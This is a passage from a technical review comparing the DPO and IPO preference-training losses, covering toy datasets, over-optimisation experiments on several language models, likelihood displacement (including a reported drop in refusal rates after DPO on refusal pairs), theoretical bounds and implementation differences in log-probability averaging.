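The original formula with average win rates gives the same answer. If $\mu$ is uniform, the win rates are 5/6, 1/2 and 1/6, and adjacent rates differ by 1/3.

On D2, every response has one win and one loss, so the reference policy is optimal for IPO at any $\tau$, as it is for DPO. We therefore can't use this cycle to distinguish between the two methods.

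#### A response that never wins

The third dataset, D3, is meant to show the opposite failure, in which a response never wins and DPO drives its probability to zero. Azar and colleagues argue that this failure is more common in practice, because when there are many possible responses and little data, most responses appear once or not at all. They report that DPO drove the response's probability to zero at every $\tau$, while under IPO the probability depended on $\tau$.

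The dataset as printed can't have produced this result. Both versions of the paper define D3 as two preferences, $a$ over $b$ and $b$ over $a$, so it never contains $c$. The score of $c$ cancels out of the margin between $a$ and $b$ and receives no gradient from either loss. The two preferences contradict each other, so the best margin between $a$ and $b$ is zero. If training starts from a uniform policy, both methods should stay there, apart from small fluctuations from random batches.

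The claim itself is correct, and adding a comparison in which $b$ beats $c$ is enough to demonstrate it. This still leaves $a$ and $c$ uncompared, as the paper describes. DPO then pushes the probability of $c$ towards zero at any $\tau$. IPO sets the margin of $b$ over $c$ to $1/(2\tau)$ and keeps $a$ and $b$ equal, so the optimal policy produces $c$ 23% of the time at $\tau = 1$ and 0.3% of the time at $\tau = 0.1$. The paper probably omits a preference from its description of the dataset, although neither version gives enough detail to confirm this.

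#### A thousand responses

The conference version adds a larger test with 1,000 responses that raters like equally, so every true preference is 50%. The reference policy is uniform, so the optimal policy is too. Azar and colleagues sampled 1,000 random preferences and trained for 60 epochs. With about two appearances per response, chance alone should produce roughly 230 responses that only win, 230 that only lose and 135 that never appear.

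At low $\tau$, both methods ended up far from the uniform policy. DPO pushed some losing responses to a probability of about $e^{-57}$. As $\tau$ increased, DPO stayed far from uniform, while IPO came close to it. In a second test with 100 responses and between 100 and 1,000 preferences, both methods approached the uniform policy as the data grew, and IPO needed only a fraction of the samples DPO did.

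These tests show that DPO can treat random labels as near-certain preferences and that a larger $\tau$ doesn't reliably prevent it. They are weaker evidence that IPO learns better, because the reference policy is already the right answer. A model left at the reference policy would get a perfect score, and any method that stays closer to the reference will look more efficient. To show that IPO makes better use of data, a test would need true preferences that differ from the reference, so that staying close to it would also lower the score.

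## Do trained language models get worse as the margin grows?

In most published experiments, trained language models get better at first and then get worse as the margin grows. Azar and colleagues couldn't show this because they tested their argument only on small sets of abstract responses. Since 2024, several groups have trained language models with DPO, IPO and similar losses and measured quality along the way. It is harder to tell whether the growing margin causes the decline, because other things change as it widens. The policy moves away from the reference, the chosen responses often become less probable, and probability shifts to responses that no rater has seen.

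### Pythia models trained to summarise

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, looked for over-optimisation, meaning a fall in true quality while the training objective keeps improving. They used open Pythia language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. After supervised fine-tuning on summaries of Reddit posts, they trained each model for one epoch, a single pass through 92,000 preference pairs, with every combination of three losses and seven values of $\tau$, for a total of 63 runs. GPT-4 then compared each model's summaries of 256 held-out posts with the summaries in the dataset.

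The third loss, besides DPO and IPO, was sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC). They write all three as functions of $\tau h$:

| Method | Loss on one pair | What happens as the margin widens |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | $-\log\sigma(\tau h)$ | The push weakens but never stops |
| SLiC | $\max(0,\, 1-\tau h)$ | The push stops at $h = 1/\tau$ |
| IPO | $(\tau h - 1)^2$ | The push stops at $h = 1/\tau$ and reverses beyond it |

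In this form the IPO target is $1/\tau$, twice the target of Azar and colleagues.

For all three losses, the final win rate of the models' summaries rose with the KL divergence from the reference policy up to a point, then fell. In the runs that moved furthest from the reference, the win rate peaked after a quarter of the epoch and then fell while the KL divergence kept growing. A quarter of the epoch is about 23,000 pairs, or 180 steps at a batch size of 128. The learning rate was still warming up for the first 150 of those steps, so the win rate peaked only about 30 steps after warmup ended.

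They evaluated only a few checkpoints per run, so the true peak could lie somewhat earlier or later. With 256 posts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so small drops between two checkpoints may be noise. But the same shape appeared with every loss, and it appeared again when they trained Gemma 2 2B with DPO and SLiC on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dialogues, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

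Model size made a large difference. At the same settings, the 1B model moved much further from the reference model than the larger models did and began to decline almost immediately. The 6.9B model was the most resistant to decline.

#### The fitted curve

Earlier work on RLHF had fitted a formula for how reward depends on distance from the starting model, and Rafailov and colleagues found that it also fits their win rates. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}$ and two fitted constants $a$ and $b$, it is

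$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The formula peaks at $d^* = e^{a/b - 1}$, where $R = b\,d^*$. It is zero at $d = 0$, so $R$ is best read as the gain over the reference policy. On that reading, a policy with twice the KL divergence of the best one loses about 8% of the gain, one with four times the divergence loses 39%, and one with 7.4 times the divergence is no better than the reference.

Those last figures are less reliable than the hump itself, because two curves that fit the data about equally well give very different predictions for policies far past the peak. The formula had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well as the formula. If it starts from zero, a quadratic in $d$ loses the whole gain at four times the KL divergence of the peak.

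#### How did IPO do?

IPO was less prone to over-optimisation than DPO and SLiC, and at the same $\tau$ it generally ended closer to the reference model. The 6.9B model showed little or no decline under IPO. Rafailov and colleagues present this as consistent with Azar and colleagues' argument that the logistic loss doesn't enforce the KL constraint effectively.

Some of the difference comes from the units of $\tau$, though. Even with the wider target used here, an IPO policy would stay closer to the reference than a DPO policy at equal $\tau$ if both losses had finite optima everywhere. The 6.9B model may have shown no decline under IPO because none of the seven settings moved it far enough from the reference to cause one.

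The results are also evidence against the strongest version of the argument, that $\tau$ has no effect in DPO. For all three losses, the KL divergence at the end of training clearly depended on $\tau$. The earlier calculation for runs of fixed length predicts both this and the similar result of Asadi and colleagues.

#### Can the loss warn of the decline?

A developer watching the usual statistics wouldn't have seen the summaries getting worse. Rafailov and colleagues compared win rates with the loss and with the share of pairs that the implicit reward ranks correctly. For DPO and SLiC, ranking accuracy had almost no relation to the win rate. IPO showed a weak positive relation, but only because larger models did better on both measures, and it disappeared among models of the same size. The loss was no better than ranking accuracy as a guide to the win rate.

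These statistics come from held-out posts, so they weaken the case for stopping training when the held-out loss starts to rise. The win rate depends on the responses the model generates, which may be quite unlike either response in a preference pair.

Answer length explains only part of the problem. DPO models tend to write longer answers during training, and the implicit rewards of weaker models correlated more strongly with length than those of stronger models. But when Rafailov and colleagues added a length correction to the 2.8B model's loss, the model still over-optimised.

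### How probable should the chosen response be?

KL divergence measures how far the whole policy has moved, not how wide the margins are. In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) measured something closer to the margin. They trained two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, using DPO, IPO and a hinge loss at six settings each. On a validation set, they tracked the average log-probability per token of the chosen and rejected responses, and the gap between the two. They didn't subtract the reference policy's log-probabilities, but doing so would shift the average gap by the same amount in every run that starts from the same model, so among those runs a wider gap means a wider margin per token.

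To measure quality, they gave each model 433 prompts and used a reward model to estimate how often its answers would beat those of GPT-3.5 Turbo and other competitors.

A wider gap did not reliably produce a better model, and the settings with the widest gaps were not the best ones. Under both DPO and IPO, the win probability fell when the gap became very wide, especially after 1,000 steps. For the 62,600 pairs taken from UltraFeedback, a public dataset, 1,000 steps is about halfway through the only epoch. The best checkpoints usually gave middling probabilities to both responses, and they did not come from the runs that made the chosen response most probable and the rejected one least probable.

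Win probability had a similar relation to the chosen response's own probability. A curve with a peak fitted this relation better than a straight line, cutting the error by 24% for the 7B model and 26% for the 35B model. The peak is therefore still present at 35 billion parameters, although resistance increased with model size in the Pythia results. Answer length did not explain the pattern, because its correlation with the chosen response's probability was weak and not statistically significant in either model.

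A target margin that is too wide could explain IPO's decline, since the loss pulls the margin back only after it passes the target. At $\tau = 0.01$ the target is 50, and the squared loss will widen the margin to 50 even if quality peaks at 10.

Shi and colleagues explain the hump through diversity. As the chosen responses become less probable, the model produces more varied text, which at first helps it on new prompts. But even at this stage, models that gave the chosen responses a higher probability did better on two sets of factual questions, Natural Questions and TriviaQA. Eventually the text includes irrelevant or nonsensical tokens, and the win probability falls too.

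#### Two warning signs

They propose two signals that the useful stage has ended. Both come from the model's ten most probable next tokens.

The first is a fall in the entropy of those ten tokens. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads probability among them. Under DPO and IPO it rose early in training, as the gap in probability between the tokens of the chosen responses and other tokens narrowed. Later it fell. Shi and colleagues think that by then other tokens have become more probable than those of the chosen responses, and the model has begun to give them too much probability. Entropy often started to fall when win probability peaked.

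The second is a fall in the total probability of the ten most likely tokens. This happened with the hinge loss, where entropy kept rising. The distribution becomes so flat that the model increasingly picks tokens outside the top ten, which can cause errors such as switching language mid-answer.

Both signals take little compute, need no judge, and describe the text that the model would write, which the loss doesn't. Shi and colleagues also saw the entropy reversal when they added a term to the DPO loss that rewards a high probability for the chosen response. They suggest stopping training once entropy falls below a threshold. Fixing that threshold before training, on a model and dataset that weren't used to find the signal, would be a stricter test than matching turning points afterwards.

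### Likelihood displacement

In the earlier example, policy C had a margin of 5 although training had made the chosen response almost 500 million times less likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. It occurs when the average log-probability of the chosen responses falls along with the loss. They call the displacement benign if the lost probability goes to responses that are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

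To find out how simple a setting can make the chosen response less likely, they trained three models with DPO on a single prompt per run. Each prompt asked the model whether it agreed with a statement, and each response was one token long. The table shows the largest fall in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of the chosen token | Tokens with a different meaning that gained |
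|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 → 0.27 | none notable |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | none notable |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

When the two tokens had opposite meanings, the probability went mostly to other spellings of the chosen word, such as the same word with a space in front. When they had similar meanings, it often went to the opposite answer. For example, a model that learned to prefer "No" to "Never" became more likely to output "Yes". Razin and colleagues report similar findings with IPO in place of DPO.

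#### Which pairs cause it?

Their analysis traces displacement to similarity between the two responses as the network represents them. If the representations overlap, pushing the rejected response down also pushes the chosen one down. They turn this into a score for each pair, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES). Before predicting each token, the network computes a vector that summarises the text so far. Let $v_w$ be the sum of these vectors over the chosen response and $v_l$ the sum over the rejected one. Then

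$$\mathrm{CHES} = v_w \cdot v_l - \lVert v_w \rVert^2$$

To test the score, they selected sets of 512 pairs at five score levels, from lowest to highest, and trained a separate model on each set. On UltraFeedback, the chosen responses lost more probability as the score rose, though they became more probable on the pairs with the lowest scores.

Razin and colleagues sorted the pairs by the number of edits between the two responses and found that this measure did not identify the pairs that cause displacement. Pal and colleagues, who proposed DPO-Positive, a variant of DPO meant to keep the chosen response probable, had suggested that displacement comes from pairs whose wording differs very little.

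#### When a safety dataset makes a model less safe

The most worrying result comes from models that were already fairly safe. Razin and colleagues took unsafe prompts from the SORRY-Bench benchmark, had each model write two answers per prompt, and labelled refusals as better than compliance. In over 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals, so they used a reward model to rank them. They then trained the models on these pairs with DPO.

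The refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT, and it fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. Training had lowered the probability of the chosen refusals, and some of that probability moved to answers that complied with the request. When both answers in a pair are refusals, the loss does not penalize this shift, because the compliant answers are not in the pair.

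Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected scores prevented the drop. Adding a term that rewards a high probability for the chosen response also prevented it, but filtering raised the refusal rate more. DPO also caused no drop when the models' own answers were replaced with responses from a varied set of other models, labelled by people. The chosen responses in those pairs became more probable.

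#### Displacement is often harmless

A falling probability for the chosen responses is not in itself a sign of failure. Developers usually fine-tune the reference policy on the chosen responses first, so those responses resemble samples from the reference. Rafailov and colleagues point out that their average log-ratio is then approximately

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}\right] \approx -\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi\big)$$

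A KL divergence can't be negative, so any movement away from the reference, whether it helps or hurts, tends to lower the average. In their runs, the win rate rose at first, even as the chosen responses lost probability, and fell only later, the same pattern as before. Razin and colleagues likewise note that DPO often improves general instruction following, which suggests that displacement is usually harmless there.

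Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, trained a tiny network on 4 prompts and 10 responses: 4 chosen, 4 rejected and 2 that appeared in no preference pair. Under DPO, the chosen responses first gained probability. Later, the chosen and rejected responses both lost probability, and the two unseen responses gained it. A run that stopped during the first phase would show no displacement.

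### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

More recent papers have found the same problems, mostly in models of modest size. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports that the probabilities of both chosen and rejected responses can fall in Pythia-410M while the separation between them improves. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the Reddit summaries for four epochs. By the second epoch, the DPO model won well under half of its comparisons with its starting model. SquaredPO, a variant designed to resist displacement, didn't decline like this and beat DPO significantly from the second epoch on.

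*Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane, 2026) tests the predictions about the margin directly. As in the two-response calculation above, the theory predicts that the DPO margin grows with the logarithm of training time and the IPO margin settles at $1/(2\tau)$. Because the rate of growth depends on the network, they fitted one extra number to runs with clean labels and kept it fixed when they flipped some of the labels. Across five model families, they report that DPO margins grew in the predicted form on clean labels. With flipped labels, the theory predicts that the margin levels off at a finite value, and they report an 8% error for this prediction.

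The plateau suggests that the models had not memorised every label. Each flipped pair still has only one label, so memorising it would have widened that pair's margin without limit in the wrong direction. The runs lasted 2,000 steps with an effective batch of 4 pairs, so the models processed only about 8,000 pairs. Over so short a run, the contradictory labels apparently influenced how the models scored pairs in general, much as happened through shared parameters in the example with long and short responses. Longer training on the same pairs could undo this.

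### Does the margin cause the harm?

The main evidence that larger margins help make models worse comes from comparing runs with different values of $\tau$. Smaller values gave wider gaps, larger KL divergences and, past a certain point, worse models. IPO, which bounds the margin, declined less on the Reddit summaries. But changing $\tau$ affects more than the final margin. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) shows that it also changes the path the weights take during training, and therefore how strongly each later step moves the margin.

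The Pythia models declined after a quarter of an epoch, and the Command R models about halfway through one. This timing fits poorly with the argument about infinite optima. During the first epoch the model trains on each pair for the first time, so on average each step follows the gradient of the loss over all raters, including those who would have disagreed with the recorded label. That loss has a finite optimum wherever raters disagree. A single label can push a margin towards infinity only when the model trains on the same pair again.

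Even a finite optimal margin can be very large. If 80% of raters agree, the optimal DPO margin at $\tau = 0.01$ is 139. Declines in the first epoch may therefore show only that $\tau$ was too small. The collapse of Llama-3-8B-Instruct in its second epoch is a more plausible example of harm from having no finite optimum, because the model was then seeing every pair again.

SLiC provides a second test because its loss stops pushing once the margin reaches $1/\tau$. If endless pushing were the main problem, SLiC should have behaved like IPO, but in the Pythia runs it performed much like DPO. The margin explanation could still hold if pulling the margin back to the target matters more than ending the push. Updates on other pairs can carry a margin past $1/\tau$, and only IPO brings it back. Nobody has separated these two effects in a language model.

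Coverage, or how far the training pairs include the responses the trained policy may produce, explains more of the evidence. Rafailov and colleagues give a minimal example with two labels, one preferring $a$ to $b$ and the other $b$ to $a$, as in the printed D3. A policy that gives $a$ and $b$ 50% each minimises the loss, but so does one that gives nearly everything to $c$, a response no rater has seen. Both policies have a margin of zero. Rafailov and colleagues also trained a small recurrent network on one preference between two sequences, with $\tau$ at 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved a substantial share of the probability to sequences outside the pair.

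The refusal experiments also suggest that a growing margin does not by itself make a model worse. DPO widens the margin on any pair, but refusal rates held up when the two responses were distinct and collapsed only when they were too similar. Razin and colleagues also found likelihood displacement with IPO, so bounding the margin does not prevent it.

A wider margin probably still contributes to the harm. Reaching it usually takes more updates to the shared weights, which creates more chances to shift probability to the wrong responses. The amount of harm depends on which responses gain probability, and that depends more on the preference pairs and the network than on the shape of the loss.

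A direct test would compare DPO and IPO checkpoints with the same measured KL divergence but different margins on the training pairs. If the policies with wider margins produced worse text, the margin itself would affect quality. If they did equally well, IPO's advantage on the Reddit summaries would come from staying closer to the reference, and a DPO run might stay equally close with a larger $\tau$ or an earlier stop.

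## Does the squared loss train better models than the logistic loss?

When developers tune both methods, the best models from DPO and IPO seem about equally good, but IPO keeps its quality for longer if training continues. The two most informative comparisons come from Google and use nearly the same set-up, a T5 language model with roughly 700 million parameters trained on pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. One found a tie and the other found a clear advantage for IPO. Many other results are hard to interpret because implementations of IPO differ in whether they add or average the log-probabilities of a response's tokens.

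### Preference losses as classifiers

*Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) treats preference training as binary classification. The model predicts which of two responses won, and $\tau h$ is its score for the right answer. Any standard classification loss $f$ then gives a preference loss $f(\tau h)$. DPO, IPO and SLiC all have this form, and all three losses are convex in the margin. As in the Pythia experiments, IPO's target here is $1/\tau$, not $1/(2\tau)$.

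To compare how strongly the losses regularise, they approximate each one near the start of training, when $h$ is small:

$$f(\tau h) \approx f(0) + f'(0)\,\tau h + \tfrac{1}{2} f''(0)\,\tau^2 h^2$$

Since $f'(0)$ is negative, the linear term rewards a wider margin. The quadratic term penalises a margin far from zero, and its weight depends on the curvature of the loss, $f''(0)$. Together they are lowest at

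$$h = \frac{1}{\tau}\cdot\frac{|f'(0)|}{f''(0)}$$

Near the reference policy, every smooth loss therefore behaves like IPO with $\tau$ multiplied by $f''(0)/|f'(0)|$. This ratio is 1 for the squared loss and 1/2 for the logistic loss, so DPO needs a $\tau$ twice as large for the same regularisation. With the target used by Azar and colleagues, it needs a $\tau$ four times as large, which matches the earlier calculation for raters who are almost evenly split.

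The approximation fails when the margin is wide. At $\tau = 0.1$, it puts DPO's best margin at 20, but at that margin the true logistic loss still pushes the margin wider with 24% of its initial strength.

Tang and colleagues also tried three classification losses that nobody had yet used for preference training. For each of the six losses, the table lists the ratio at the start and how far the trained policies moved from the reference when $\tau$ was large.

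| Loss | $f(z)$, where $z = \tau h$ | $f''(0)/\lvert f'(0)\rvert$ | KL divergence at large $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared (IPO) | $(z-1)^2$ | 1 | lowest |
| Truncated squared | $\max(0,\,1-z)^2$ | 1 | lowest |
| Hinge (SLiC) | $\max(0,\,1-z)$ | 0 | middle |
| Logistic (DPO) | $\log(1+e^{-z})$ | 1/2 | highest |
| Exponential | $e^{-z}$ | 1 | highest |
| Savage | $1/(1+e^{z})^2$ | 1/2 | highest |

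The ratio doesn't predict the last column well. The exponential loss has the same ratio as the squared loss, but its policies moved about as far as DPO's. The hinge loss has no curvature at zero, but its policies stayed closer than DPO's. The three losses with the highest divergence all keep decreasing as the margin widens, however wide it gets.

The truncated squared loss is identical to IPO up to the target margin and flat beyond it, so it stops pushing the margin up but never pulls it back. If the pull mattered a lot, IPO's policies should have stayed closer to the reference than those trained with the truncated loss, but the two losses behaved similarly. This is some evidence that IPO keeps policies close to the reference mainly because its push weakens as the margin approaches the target, not because it pulls the margin back afterward.

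### Quality at the same distance from the reference

For their main experiment, Tang and colleagues trained a preference model with 11 billion parameters and used it to relabel all the summary pairs. They later used the same model to judge the trained policies' summaries on 256 prompts against those of a strong fixed policy. They trained policies with each loss at values of $\tau$ including 0.01 and 100, for 20,000 steps at two learning rates, and evaluated a checkpoint every 2,000 steps.

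With every loss, the win rate rose with the KL divergence and then fell. The six curves looked similar, with peaks of about the same height at about the same divergence. For a given loss, the points for different values of $\tau$ also lay on one curve, so a developer could reach most points on it either by changing $\tau$ or by training for longer. Extreme values of $\tau$ still hurt, as DPO quickly moved too far from the reference at $\tau = 0.01$ and hardly moved far enough to improve at $\tau = 100$.

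The best $\tau$ did depend on the loss, at about 1 for the squared and truncated squared losses and mostly about 10 for the others. This gap is larger than the factor of two that the approximation predicts for DPO, but the values they mention are powers of ten, so it may be only one step on the grid. The best overall value for DPO was also about 1 when they compared whole training runs instead of the best checkpoints.

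At small $\tau$, the losses moved the policy almost equally far. This makes sense because $\tau h$ then stays close to zero for much of the run, where only the linear term of each loss matters. At $\tau = 0.01$, IPO's target in this form is 100, a bound the policy may never get near.

The same model labelled the pairs and judged the results, so the labels contain none of the disagreement found among human raters. This could hide an advantage of IPO, which limits the damage from a single misleading label. But Tang and colleagues also trained on the original human labels and had PaLM-2, a Google language model, compare 2,000 summaries with those of the starting model. All the losses did best with $\tau$ between 0.1 and 1, and their best results were similar. In direct comparisons between the policies trained at $\tau = 0.1$, most results were close to even.

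#### Does a smaller margin mean a smaller divergence?

Tang and colleagues show that IPO's penalty on squared margins is closely related to the KL penalty in RLHF. If the pairs come from the current policy instead of a fixed dataset, the gradient of the squared margin is proportional to the gradient of the KL divergence. The penalties therefore differ only in whether they apply to responses from the dataset or from the current policy.

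That difference can matter, as in one of their toy examples, where the reference policy is a mixture of three bell curves and training can only shift the whole mixture sideways. The squared penalty, measured on samples from a fixed distribution, has several local minima away from zero shift. Gradient descent could settle in one of them and leave the policy far from the reference.

In the language model runs with IPO, the squared margin and the KL divergence rose together when $\tau$ was large. When $\tau$ was small and the margins grew quickly, the squared margin no longer predicted the divergence well. Tang and colleagues add that even where the two are correlated, the divergence varies by an order of magnitude more, from about 0.3 to 32 while the squared penalty goes from about 0.03 to 3.2. That is true in absolute terms, but both grow by a factor of about 100, so this result alone doesn't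 show that the divergence is hard to control through the margin.

### A bound that depends on curvature

Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, argue that the squared loss should do better and support this with a theorem and an experiment. Their theorem concerns how close a trained policy $\pi$ is to a benchmark policy $\pi^*$, which minimises the expected loss on every possible pair at once. In practice, a training run stops with a loss slightly above the minimum, and $\varepsilon$ denotes this excess.

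The first step uses the excess loss $\varepsilon$ to bound the error in the margins. If the loss has curvature of at least $c$ around its minimum, a margin that is off by $e$ raises the loss by at least $c e^2/2$. The average squared error in the margins is therefore at most $2\varepsilon/c$. If the loss is flat, the margins can have large errors that barely raise it.

That bound covers only responses like those in the training data. The second step extends it to the responses that $\pi^*$ would produce, which multiplies the squared error by a coverage constant $C$. A simple condition that guarantees coverage is that $\pi^*$ produces no response more than $C$ times as often as it appears in the data. Under this condition, if $\pi^*$ gives nearly all its probability to a response that makes up 1% of the data, $C$ is about 100.

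The last step converts errors in the scores into a divergence between policies. If no margin exceeds $R$, the result is, up to constant factors,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi) \;\lesssim\; \sqrt{\frac{C\,\varepsilon}{c}} \;+\; e^{R}\,\frac{C\,\varepsilon}{c}$$

The squared loss has constant curvature. The logistic loss has curvature $\sigma(\tau h)\,\sigma(-\tau h)$ with respect to $\tau h$, which shrinks exponentially as the margin grows. DPO is therefore worse than IPO in both terms, because a wide margin lowers $c$ and raises $R$.

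Agarwal and colleagues estimated both quantities at the end of their own training runs:

| Loss | Average margin at the end | Curvature |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, $\tau = 0.1$ | 73.2 | 0.00066 |
| IPO, $\tau = 0.5$ | 4.7 | 2.0 |

With these curvatures, an excess loss of 0.001 limits the typical error in $\tau h$ to about 0.03 under IPO, but only to about 1.7 under DPO. The corresponding errors in the margin itself are 0.06 for IPO and 17 for DPO.

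(The IPO margin in the table is a little puzzling. Agarwal and colleagues use the same form of the loss as Tang and colleagues, so the target at $\tau = 0.5$ is 2, and an average of 4.7 is well above it. The figure may be an average of absolute values, or it may come from a run with another $\tau$.)

The theorem is weaker support for IPO than it first appears, because each loss has its own benchmark. On a pair where a fraction $p$ of raters prefer the first response, the logistic benchmark sets $\tau h$ to the log-odds of $p$, while the squared one sets it to $2p - 1$. The bound therefore shows that IPO gets close to its own target policy, but not whether that policy writes better summaries than DPO's target.

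The theorem also assumes that a single policy can minimise the loss on every pair. For the squared loss, this requires preference probabilities to rise linearly with the difference between two scores. If $a$ beats $b$ 80% of the time and $b$ beats $c$ 80% of the time, $a$ would have to beat $c$ 110% of the time, compared with 94% under Bradley–Terry. Agarwal and colleagues accept that the model behind the squared loss is less realistic.

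Finally, the bound is too loose to be informative for DPO. With $R = 73$, the factor $e^R$ is about $5 \times 10^{31}$. An upper limit that large doesn't show that DPO will produce a terrible policy, so the case for IPO rests mostly on the experiment.

### An experiment in which DPO collapsed

Agarwal and colleagues fine-tuned a T5 model with 770 million parameters on the preferred summaries and then trained it with each loss for 20,000 steps, with 32 pairs per step. They tried $\tau$ at 0.1, 0.5 and 1. DPO did best at 0.1. IPO did about equally well at all three, so they reported its results at 0.5. At regular intervals, Gemini 1.0 Ultra compared the trained model's summaries with those of the starting model.

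Both methods improved at a similar rate at first and peaked after about 2,000 steps. DPO then collapsed, while IPO stayed near its best for the rest of the run. The log-probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected summaries fell mildly under IPO and very steeply under DPO.

They repeated the runs without the reference policy, so that the loss depended only on the ratio between the two responses' probabilities under the trained policy. Training with the logistic loss collapsed again, with a final margin of 72.9. Training with the squared loss was stable again, though consistently a bit worse than standard IPO. Since the pattern was the same with and without the reference policy, the cause is more likely to be the shape of the loss than its use of the reference. All the runs also included a small explicit KL penalty with a weight of 0.005, which wasn't enough to keep DPO from collapsing.

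The timing of DPO's decline fits the argument about single labels. If the training set had 92,000 pairs, as in the Pythia experiments, the first 2,000 steps covered about 70% of the first epoch, and DPO had collapsed by step 5,000, in the second epoch. Its quality would then have fallen as the model was starting to see the same labels again. Over the full run, the model would have seen each pair about seven times.

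However, the prompt described the judge, Gemini, as an expert who "prefers very short and high quality summaries". Since DPO tends to lengthen answers, some of the measured decline could be a penalty for length. That penalty probably can't explain a collapse this large, but a judge without this instruction might have found a smaller gap.

### Why did one comparison find a tie?

The two groups used very similar models, the same kind of data and the same optimiser, Adafactor, so the remaining differences are informative.

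| | Tang and colleagues | Agarwal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | $10^{-5}$ or $3 \times 10^{-5}$ | $10^{-4}$, after 2,000 warm-up steps |
| Range of $\tau$ | included 0.01 and 100 | 0.1 to 1 |
| What they compared | mostly the best checkpoints, or policies at equal KL divergence | quality throughout a run |
| Judge | 11B preference model; PaLM-2 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, told to prefer very short summaries |
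| Result | similar peaks for all losses | similar early gains, then DPO collapsed |

The two papers differ most in what they compared. Tang and colleagues asked how good a policy each loss can reach if the developer picks the right $\tau$ and checkpoint, while Agarwal and colleagues asked what happens if the developer fixes $\tau$ and keeps training. Both papers can be right, because DPO can produce policies as good as IPO's before further training makes them bad.

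The learning rate probably matters too. At three to ten times the rate Tang and colleagues used, the same number of steps takes the policy much further from the reference. DPO peaked at 2,000 steps, just as the learning rate finished warming up to its maximum. Agarwal and colleagues report a single learning rate for both losses, which may have suited IPO better, and the experiment can't show whether DPO would have collapsed at $10^{-5}$.

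They also did not try DPO at a $\tau$ above 1, although Tang and colleagues found its best checkpoints at about 10. A larger $\tau$ keeps DPO's margins narrower over a long training run. But among the values they did try, DPO did no better at 0.5 or 1 than at 0.1, so a larger value might not have helped.

### Summed or averaged log-probabilities?

IPO has clearly done worse than DPO on some benchmarks. On MT-Bench, which scores a model's answers to two-turn questions out of ten, Mistral models that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning scored 6.75 after DPO and 6.18 after IPO. When training started from the pretrained model instead, the scores were 4.92 after DPO and 3.11 after IPO. These gaps could reflect a real weakness of IPO, but a poor choice of $\tau$ or an implementation detail that the formula for the loss doesn't show can also lower a score.

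Many developers train with TRL, an open-source library from Hugging Face. Hugging Face used it to compare DPO, IPO and KTO, which learns from labels on single responses instead of pairs. The company later had to correct how its IPO code combined the log-probabilities of the tokens in a response. Argilla's *RLHF and alternatives*, a tutorial on preference methods, told readers to use the development version of TRL for IPO because of a "discrepancy". An older page of the *TRL documentation* explains that the IPO loss averages these log-probabilities, while the DPO loss adds them up, and it attributes the averaging to the IPO paper.

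The formula of Azar and colleagues uses the probability of the whole response, so it doesn't average over tokens. Their experiments couldn't settle whether to average, because the responses were abstract items with no tokens.

#### What averaging does to the target

Suppose that both responses in a pair have $n$ tokens. Averaging divides the margin by $n$, and the loss becomes

$$\left(\frac{h}{n} - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\left(h - \frac{n}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

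At $\tau = 0.1$, the target is 5 for the whole response if the code sums log-probabilities, but 5 per token if it averages them. Averaging is therefore equivalent to dividing $\tau$ by the response length and scaling down the loss.

| Tokens per response | Target for $h$, summed | Target for $h$, averaged | Initial slope, summed | Initial slope, averaged | $\tau$ at which averaging gives a target of 5 |
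|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 100 | −10 | −0.5 | 2 |
| 40 | 5 | 200 | −10 | −0.25 | 4 |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | −10 | −0.05 | 20 |

The first five columns of numbers, which are for $\tau = 0.1$, suggest why averaging could seem to repair IPO. With 200-token responses, averaging cuts the initial slope from 200 times DPO's to exactly DPO's, so under plain gradient descent a learning rate taken from DPO would no longer be far too high.

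But averaging at the same $\tau$ also removes most of the restraint IPO was designed to provide. At a margin of 50, averaged IPO on 200-token responses still has a slope of −0.0475, about 70 times as steep as DPO's, and the slope stays negative until the margin reaches 1,000. That theoretical bound is so high that averaged IPO restrains the policy less than DPO does over any normal run.

A target of 5 per token is also hard to reach without making the rejected response far less likely. If the chosen response in the earlier made-up pair has 40 tokens, its log-probability of −42 under the reference is about −1 per token. Because a probability can't exceed 1, the chosen response can gain at most about 1 per token. The other 4 per token would have to come from the rejected response, whose log-probability would fall by about 160.

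#### Responses of different lengths

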